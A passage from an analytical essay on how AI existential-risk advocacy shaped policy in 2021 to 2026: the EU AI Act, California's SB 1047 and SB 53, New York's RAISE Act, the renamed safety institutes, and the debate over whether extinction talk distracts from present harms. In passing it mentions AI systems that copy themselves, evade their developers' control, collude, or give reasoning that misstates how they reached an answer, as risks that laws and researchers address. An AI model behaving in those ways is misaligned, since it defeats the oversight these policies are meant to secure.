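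The European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by its use, with strict duties for systems that sort job applicants or assist the police, and it had no clear place for models with many uses. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to bring these general-purpose systems into the law, and national governments were adding them to drafts before ChatGPT came out.

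ChatGPT made the subject much more prominent, and the European Parliament asked for tougher rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on these models with self-regulation, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. Negotiators compromised that December. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, and the developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties:

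- to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to report serious incidents;
- to protect the model against theft and attack.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that threshold in under 12 days, and GPT-4's training probably exceeded it.

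"Systemic risk" in the Act covers threats to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so it is far wider than existential risk. But an explanatory passage repeats the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and also mentions models that might copy themselves. In 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, which Bengio had helped to draft, for complying with the duties. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must examine. Most leading American developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

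The duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to models, which Britain's institute can only request.

Advocates have a stronger claim to have shaped the agenda here than in most places, because they pointed out the gap before ChatGPT was released. It is much less certain that they changed the outcome. Even without them, a parliament preparing a long AI law in 2023 would almost certainly have added something about ChatGPT, though perhaps nothing about models that escape control.

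### SB 1047 in California

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill called SB 1047. In California, outside groups often help write a bill and campaign for it as its official sponsors. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI; and an organisation that campaigns on economic inequality.

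The final bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's own actions. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

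Wang calls these concerns existential because they extend to human extinction, and correctly notes that a model could satisfy SB 1047 and still fail the White House's earlier test of safety. For example, a biased hiring system could fail that test without killing anyone. But 50 million deaths would still be far short of extinction, and someone who had never heard of longtermism could want a law to prevent them.

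Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. They argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, discourage companies from publishing models openly, and regulate a national issue at the state level. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made many of them, including dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the cases in which the attorney general could sue before any harm occurred. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

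Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted stricter rules for AI used in risky settings. The first objection is partly right, for the same reason that computing thresholds become outdated. But a law that covered smaller models would have burdened far more companies, and the bill's opponents would probably not have preferred it.

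SB 1047 is the clearest case of advocacy in this period. Its sponsors had access to lawmakers, chose the subject and helped write the text, but the bill did not become law.

### The reversals of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting duty after less than 15 months. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The French hosts named it the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and public services. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

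The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. British officials gave a different reason from Vance's. They said the text did not adequately address national security or provide enough practical clarity about global governance.

On 14 February, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and says it will not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. That is not quite right, since Sunak had promised in 2023 that it would study social harms like bias and misinformation as well as extreme risks.

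The new name was a bigger setback for people worried about discrimination than for people worried about catastrophe, because the institute continued to work on catastrophic risks. But the announcement did not mention losing control of AI, the danger that had set safety researchers apart from others concerned about weapons. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the technology industry, saw the change as a turn toward military and security uses of frontier AI, and warned that such systems are vulnerable to cyberattack. The Labour Party, which won power in July 2024, had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025.

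The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's new duties include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control over AI is hard to count as a demonstrable risk, because nobody can demonstrate it on a large scale before it happens.

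Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, MacKenzie welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission under another name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. Later events support MacKenzie's view on testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the centre evaluate their models before release, and that earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on new terms. By then the White House was considering whether to require advance clearance for new models. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and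 that the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

Carvao is right that the priorities moved. The agreements are voluntary, and they have not restored the duty to report that Trump revoked.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

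SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Qualifying causes include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

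Wiener left out the annual audits, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A company can mostly comply with the law by publishing a modest plan and following it, and a $1 million penalty is trivial for a firm that earns $500 million. The largest developers had already promised such plans in Seoul, so the law mainly prevents them from quietly abandoning those plans. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

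New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the final law and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature bring it close to California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for companies to report safety incidents, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The act also creates an office to oversee the developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

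Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which no longer has any force in federal policy, therefore survives in state law.

### How much was the advocates' doing?

| Case | Access | Agenda | Wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Some, afterwards | Partly | Little | No pause |
| Britain and Bletchley | Yes | Largely | Yes, but "catastrophic" instead of "extinction" in the declaration | Probably earlier and better testing; effect on models mostly unknown |
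| US executive order | Yes | Partly | Yes, in the section on the largest models | A reporting duty, since revoked |
| EU rules | Yes | Partly, and before ChatGPT | Yes | Possibly duties on loss of control |
| SB 1047 | Yes, as a sponsor | Yes | Yes | Vetoed |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, in weakened form |

The agenda and outcome columns are judgements, and there are explanations other than advocacy. The most obvious is ChatGPT, which explains why governments acted in 2023 and not in 2019. Existential-risk advocates had been making much the same case for two decades, and most governments ignored them until millions of people had used a chatbot. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers in a panic in June 2023, when they had barely begun to consider how to respond to such systems.

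Chinese officials faced the same technology as their American counterparts, and in October 2023 they drafted guidance under which companies would sample 4,000 items from each set of training data and reject the whole set if more than 5% was "illegal and negative information". Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reports this alongside the rise of several new American groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, that wanted lawmakers to prevent an AI catastrophe. One of the groups had already met two dozen lawmakers. China and the United States differ too much for a clean comparison, but the Chinese guidance shows that alarm about chatbots can produce a policy that does not mention extinction.

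Warnings from scientists mattered a great deal, and Hinton and Bengio did not owe theirs to effective altruism. Sunak cited leading experts and developers, not the Center for AI Safety, and the scientists' reputation made him listen. But the Center, which had $9 million from effective altruist donors, presented the scientists with a statement containing the word "extinction" and collected their signatures. The scientists and the movement would probably each have achieved less alone.

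National security best explains which work survived at the two renamed institutes. Both kept their work on biological weapons and cyberattacks, which defence officials would have wanted under any government. The British institute dropped bias from its remit, and both announcements left out loss of control. Wang adds that fear of catastrophe can strengthen the case for beating China to advanced AI, even though such a race might make catastrophe more likely. Advocates who relied on security arguments gained lasting institutions but had less say over their purpose.

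The policy results fit the companies' interests more closely than anything else. The leading labs did not want a moratorium or SB 1047, and neither took effect. They accepted voluntary testing and promises about their own safety plans, and the resulting policies relied on both. Some critics suspect that large companies welcome such rules because small rivals cannot afford to comply. The American legislation is poor evidence for this, since SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train and the main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

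The European Union is the main exception to the pattern. It kept binding duties in its AI law despite resistance from industry and three of its largest member states. Work on the law had begun before ChatGPT was released.

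## The charge of distraction from present harms, 2022 to 2026

While governments were taking up the idea that AI might cause a catastrophe, researchers who studied bias, surveillance and working conditions objected. They argued that talk of extinction did harm by drawing attention away from the people AI systems were already hurting.

This worry predates ChatGPT. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, said that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to tell, but that this doesn't make them "where the greatest risk lies". In late 2022, soon after FTX collapsed, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on racial and gender bias in face-analysis software, criticized effective altruism by name in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. Gebru (2022) wrote that the movement was "driving the research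 agenda" in AI and had set off a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru and three other researchers. They replied within days. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI systems do now, including the exploitation of workers, theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people affected to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

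They argued mainly that describing a chatbot as a powerful mind that might escape leads people to ask how to contain it, when they should be asking what its makers did and who should be held responsible. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

They overstated their case in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. It had asked for legal liability and for watermarks on AI-generated content, and they agreed with the request for watermarks, although neither request made the letter famous.

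A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* brought the charge to a wider audience. It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). The editorial also said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

These critics were making several claims at once:

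- Public attention: people who hear about extinction worry less about bias, job losses or misinformation.
- Research money: funding and talent go to hypothetical dangers when they could go to documented ones.
- Legislators' time: politicians write rules for future systems and neglect the ones in use.
- Company accountability: firms talk about distant catastrophes to avoid rules on the products they sell today.

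None of these criticisms requires extinction to be impossible. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the critics' fear as one of "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until the speculative risks are dealt with. That wait might never end, since a danger to all of humanity will always affect more people than a biased hiring system and so take priority. Strong longtermists do accept this ranking, though many others who worry about AI do not.

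Huw Price, who co-founded the existential-risk centre at Cambridge, replied that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimated that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and thought a technology that might kill everyone should be at least that safe. Nature's editors could not have known that the danger was so small. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop discussing extinction altogether, but it does not settle how much money or time the subject deserves. Price himself wanted one community to work on both kinds of risk.

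### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the charge from newspaper and blog articles so that they could check each part. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group is not neutral. Their version runs as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
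2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

Both premises need causal evidence. To establish any of the four effects, a critic has to show that it occurred and that talk of extinction caused it. The second premise also requires evidence that the effect took something away from work on present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were becoming common. Swoboda and colleagues attribute both the investment and the warnings to ChatGPT. Even if the warnings had attracted some of the money, companies could have spent part of it on fixing current problems.

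They also argue that attention is not always zero-sum, since worry about one danger of AI can lead people to notice others. But they accept that some conflicts are real. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data may help the people a model would otherwise insult, but someone worried about losing control of AI may think it achieves nothing.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported". That is fair to the articles they examined, which mostly asserted the effects without testing them, but Swoboda and colleagues had no direct test for most of the effects either. Their verdict leaves the burden of proof on the critics, and a critic could reasonably argue that advocates of a new priority should have to show that it does not detract from existing ones.

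### Public attention

Only the claim about public attention has had a proper experimental test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one of three topics: existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

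Participants then rated various outcomes in up to three ways:

- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested many hypotheses, which makes some false positives likely. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

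| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
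| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Most ratings of immediate harms rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if talk of extinction distracted readers. In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

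The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Critics would predict this fall, because bias may look small beside the end of the world. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it, but the plausible range for the true effect, calculated from the unadjusted p-value, is wide, from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

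The experiment also does not test part of what the critics fear. Participants who read about extinction read five extra items while the control group read nothing, so the items did not displace other coverage. Newspapers have limited space, and a story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest. People can also rate every problem as serious, but they have limited time and money to give and must choose among causes. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions only once, after a few short texts, whereas the public heard about extinction for months.

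In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments tested ordinary readers and cannot show how legislators, editors or foundations behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

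Search data roughly show what people looked up outside an experiment. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a late 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety camp. He found that Google searches for most prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose after the spring of 2023, when extinction was in the news. He then tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. For most topics, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on searches. It was associated with somewhat fewer searches about copyright, but with more for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. The calculation assumes that nothing he left out affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe in a year with so much AI news.

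Critics have also accused the media of giving doomsayers too much space. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists accuse technology leaders and other celebrities of "monopolizing" the global discussion. Counts of news articles do not support such a strong word. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 of the articles, then sorted the effects into six kinds. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. In Europe, 9.0% of articles mentioned existential risks and 52.2% mentioned societal risks.

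Counting articles gives a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton the same weight as a short item about a chatbot, and it can't show what editors would have printed without the open letters. The tone of the coverage did change. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found more language of danger and warning after ChatGPT's release, and more references to "AI risks" that did not specify a risk. Readers of such articles might become more worried without learning about either extinction or bias.

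### Research money and divided researchers

Effective altruist donors have spent far more on AI safety than the best-known ethics groups have received. Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million by 2023, while the Ford Foundation's grant to the Algorithmic Justice League that August was $1.33 million over three years. But to show that AI safety diverted money from ethics research, critics need evidence that ethics researchers would otherwise have received some of it. Most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI would probably have gone to its other causes, such as pandemic prevention or global health, rather than to research on bias.

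The ethics groups' donors kept funding them in 2023. Grunewald found that in 2021 Ford had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. The 2023 grant was more than twice as large and covered a shorter period. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute also received new money in August 2023, and that November ten American foundations announced over $200 million for work on AI's current harms. These figures are hard to reconcile with a sudden loss of funding, but donors plan grants many months ahead, so a slower shift remains possible.

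Researchers' time is a more plausible loss. A student can write only one doctoral thesis, and effective altruists offered careers advice, fellowships and salaries to students who chose safety. Grant totals don't show how many of them would otherwise have studied discrimination or worked on making AI more powerful. Industry also influences what researchers study much more than effective altruism does. In Scientific American in 2023, Hanna and Bender, who share Gebru's view of extinction talk, complained that too many AI papers come from corporate laboratories or from academics with heavy industry funding. American private investment in AI reached $100 billion in 2024.

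Conference papers give some idea of how much research the two fields have produced. Roytburg and Miller found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics in the proceedings of 12 major conferences from 2020 to 2025. Judging by the vocabulary in their titles and abstracts, 2,874 were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics, and 609 about both. The yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Ethics research has therefore not disappeared, although two of the 12 conferences specialise in it.

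Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to know who works with whom. They drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection, and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people from the same camp. They also found that only 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher could be connected through a chain of at most five co-author links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors.

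These numbers show that the camps are separate, but not necessarily hostile. Scientists mostly write with colleagues in their own specialty, and without a comparison to other fields it is hard to know whether 83.1% is unusually high. Also, 51% of authors in the network had used the vocabulary of both camps somewhere in their papers. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, which makes contact between them look fragile. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific authors dominating the network. Most importantly, co-authorship cannot show that one camp takes money from the other.

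Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the subjects of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, using their titles and abstracts. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one group. Ethics researchers studied software that manages workers, data collected without consent, and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions. Safety researchers studied AI agents that collude, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer.

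They also found seven kinds of risk that both camps study:

- AI systems whose workings nobody can interpret or explain;
- badly specified requirements for what a system should do;
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce;
- weak governance;
- secrecy about training data;
- systems that fail when conditions differ from those in training;
- malicious use.

The camps often want different things from the same research. An ethics researcher may want a bank's software to explain a rejected loan so that the applicant can challenge the decision. A safety researcher may want to inspect a model's inner workings to see whether it is deceiving its users. Funding better tools for understanding models could help both. Research on self-improving AI, however, does little for someone who has just lost a job through an automated decision.

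Safety papers have also become more similar to ethics papers, by a measure that compares the meaning of abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that this may partly reflect researchers using the same AI tools to polish their prose.

Some people in AI safety have tried to bring the two sides' concerns together. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI systems far short of superintelligence could make other existential risks worse. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), the safety researchers Brauner and Chan urged colleagues to talk about present harms as well. Experts' worries also overlap with the concerns of both sides. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas of risk that most concerned them through 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation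 of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Gebru and her co-authors had complained about the concentration of power and synthetic media in 2023.

### Legislators' time

The claim about legislators is more plausible in principle than the one about readers, because a parliament can debate only so many bills. The Bletchley summit is some evidence for it, since three of its four round tables on the risks of AI dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential agendas of this kind can make documented harms less visible.

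But politicians who discussed catastrophe in those years usually acted on present harms too. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the largest models. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. The European Union kept its rules for AI in hiring and policing when it added duties for the most powerful models. The British institute dropped bias from its work in 2025, but its new aims centred on national security and did not mention loss of control either.

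American states had enacted more than 131 laws on AI by 2024 (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), before either California or New York had a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. That paper, *Regulating AI*, examines the reports of 18 state committees set up to advise on the technology. Of these reports, 61% raised discrimination and toxic content. The reports put less emphasis on unlikely but very severe risks than academic research does. They gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks of any kind, and often discussed the risks only briefly. If state policymakers are neglecting present harms, enthusiasm for AI is a more likely cause than concern about extinction.

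Legislators elsewhere also spend time on ordinary concerns. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analysed debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what members said about threats. Protection for copyright, creative work and the media was the largest topic in what they said about regulation, at 36.1%. The analysis cannot show how much time those parliaments gave to extinction, because it covers only debates about work.

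When Hoes and Gilardi's results came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction charge and had been saying so for more than a year. He acknowledged that their experiments concerned individual opinion and that rival groups of advocates might still compete for influence over policy. He did not think this had happened, because each camp had benefited from the other's work since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

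None of this can show whether legislators would have passed stronger laws on discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction. But a critic who believes they would have should be able to name a bill that stalled because its supporters had turned to catastrophic risk, and the best-known statements of the charge include no such example.

### Company accountability

Nature's accusation about company motives is the hardest to test, because it concerns what executives hope to gain. Several heads of AI companies signed the extinction statement, which called for no specific action from them. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published by the AI education group fast.ai, asked whether the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, it argued, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at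 once and hand everything over to governments. An executive might instead think that the danger is some years away, or that a rival would carry on.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would choose such a strategy. Tobacco and energy firms usually played down the dangers of their products, and a company that warns of human extinction invites regulation. SB 1047 partly supports this argument, since concern about catastrophe produced a bill that OpenAI and Google then had to fight. It also lends the critics some support, because Altman had signed the extinction statement the year before OpenAI opposed the bill.

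To prove the accusation, critics would need a case in which a firm escaped a rule on a current product by pointing to future dangers. Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs of this and found companies behaving differently. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. In July 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop its staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which suggests an effort to conceal such risks. These are only two examples, and neither shows what lobbyists say to officials in private, so the accusation remains plausible but unproven.

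Companies can also use the charge of distraction for their own purposes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. His remarks were much like Gebru's, but Meta later opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign Europe's code of practice for the most powerful models.

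## Donors and staff in policy, 2019 to 2026

Critics who consider extinction a distraction often also object to the people who raise the subject. A handful of unelected donors pay for much of the research on AI catastrophe, for some of the think tanks that advise Washington on it, and for staff who work on AI inside Congress and federal agencies.

### "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer, of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made this complaint from inside the field. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that a subject affecting all of humanity had become tied to the beliefs of an "unrepresentative, powerful minority". They called these beliefs the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, the total view of population ethics and strong longtermism, and they thought very few people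 would accept all three. They cited a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Total utilitarians are a small part of the consequentialist group.

Cremer and Kemp argued that these values affect which remedies people choose as well as which dangers they list. In *The Precipice*, Ord ranked AI as the greatest risk of the coming century, yet he recommended research on building it safely rather than a delay or a ban. That makes sense to someone who thinks humanity would lose most of its potential without advanced technology, but others may wonder why anyone should build AI at all. A paper by Bostrom also alarmed Cremer and Kemp. It discussed fitting everyone with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, so that the police could stop people from using a technology able to destroy civilisation. They feared that governments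 would adopt such measures in an emergency and never give them up.

"Democratising Risk" (2021) borrowed a definition of "elite" from the political theorist Hélène Landemore: a group that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce, and that has decision-making powers. The field clearly fits the first half of the definition. The paper's evidence for the second half was thin: Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had cited Ord, and a United Nations report had mentioned existential risk. Neither shows that the field had decision-making powers.

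As a remedy, they suggested that citizens' assemblies consider the field's policy proposals. They thought diverse groups make fewer mistakes than small circles of experts, and that ordinary people would never agree to sacrifice a billion lives for a tiny improvement in the odds of settling the galaxy.

According to Cremer's *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication because they feared that criticising central figures would cost them grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified.

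Several funders replied below the post that it was not. MacAskill offered to help pay for more criticism, and a commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy wrote that nobody who had given such warnings spoke for it. These replies are reassuring about the funders' intentions, but a researcher whose salary depends on one or two funders may keep quiet because of a guess about how they would react, and the funders would never know.

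Other readers thought the paper was poorly argued. One complained that it tried to cover too much and never mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. This is a gap because an assembly of living citizens does not represent future people either.

A grantmaker raised a more basic objection. Someone with no interest in transhumanism might want eight billion ordinary humans to go on living on Earth for another 100,000 years, and might give future people 1% of the weight of present ones. At that weight, the 100,000 years count as much as 1,000 years of present lives, which is 25 times the roughly 40 years that people alive today have left on average. This person would therefore also put preventing extinction first, so Cremer and Kemp were wrong if they thought that only techno-utopians would reach that conclusion. Their argument about remedies was stronger.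 They had asked why the field dismissed moratoriums so readily, and 15 months later the Future of Life Institute's pause letter called for one.

### The 2024 survey

The best data on effective altruists come from the movement's own survey. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump’s AI villain* that 68.8% of respondents in 2024 were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. About 70% leaned left politically, and 4.5% leaned right. Nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the top 25 in the world, most often Oxford.

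The figures are rough because the survey's 2,078 respondents chose to take part and nobody knows the movement's true composition. They also cover all respondents, including people who work on malaria or farm animals, rather than just the much smaller group who advise governments on AI.

The respondents are similar in sex and race to the US Congress elected in 2024, in which women hold about 28% of the seats and about a quarter of members are not white. Congress is also unrepresentative of the public, but voters can remove its members. The respondents differ from the public far more in age, education and politics than in sex and race.

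### Grants to think tanks

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a new think tank in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the sum as $55 million over five years. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.9 million over three years. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services.

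After the 2021 grant, CSET put its total funding since 2019 at over $100 million, of which these two grants account for $94 million. Other donors have since contributed much smaller amounts. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $275,000 for CSET in October 2024, about 2% of what Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant provided each year.

Matheny later worked in the Biden White House and then became president of RAND, a much older research organisation that does most of its work for the federal government. After he joined, Open Philanthropy funded RAND's work. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists $5.5 million in April 2023 for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* adds $10.5 million that October, partly for a new centre on China. Later gifts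 included $14 million for biosecurity and $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, both from Open Philanthropy. With another $2.5 million in each of 2024 and 2025, the gifts total at least $41 million.

RAND takes in more than $300 million a year, so the $16 million it received from Open Philanthropy in 2023 was only about 5% of its income. RAND could have carried on much as before without that money, whereas CSET would have struggled to survive without Open Philanthropy. But all the gifts to RAND were for Matheny to spend at his own discretion. Open Philanthropy trusted his judgement enough that it had no need to tell him what to study.

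### Over $1 billion a year

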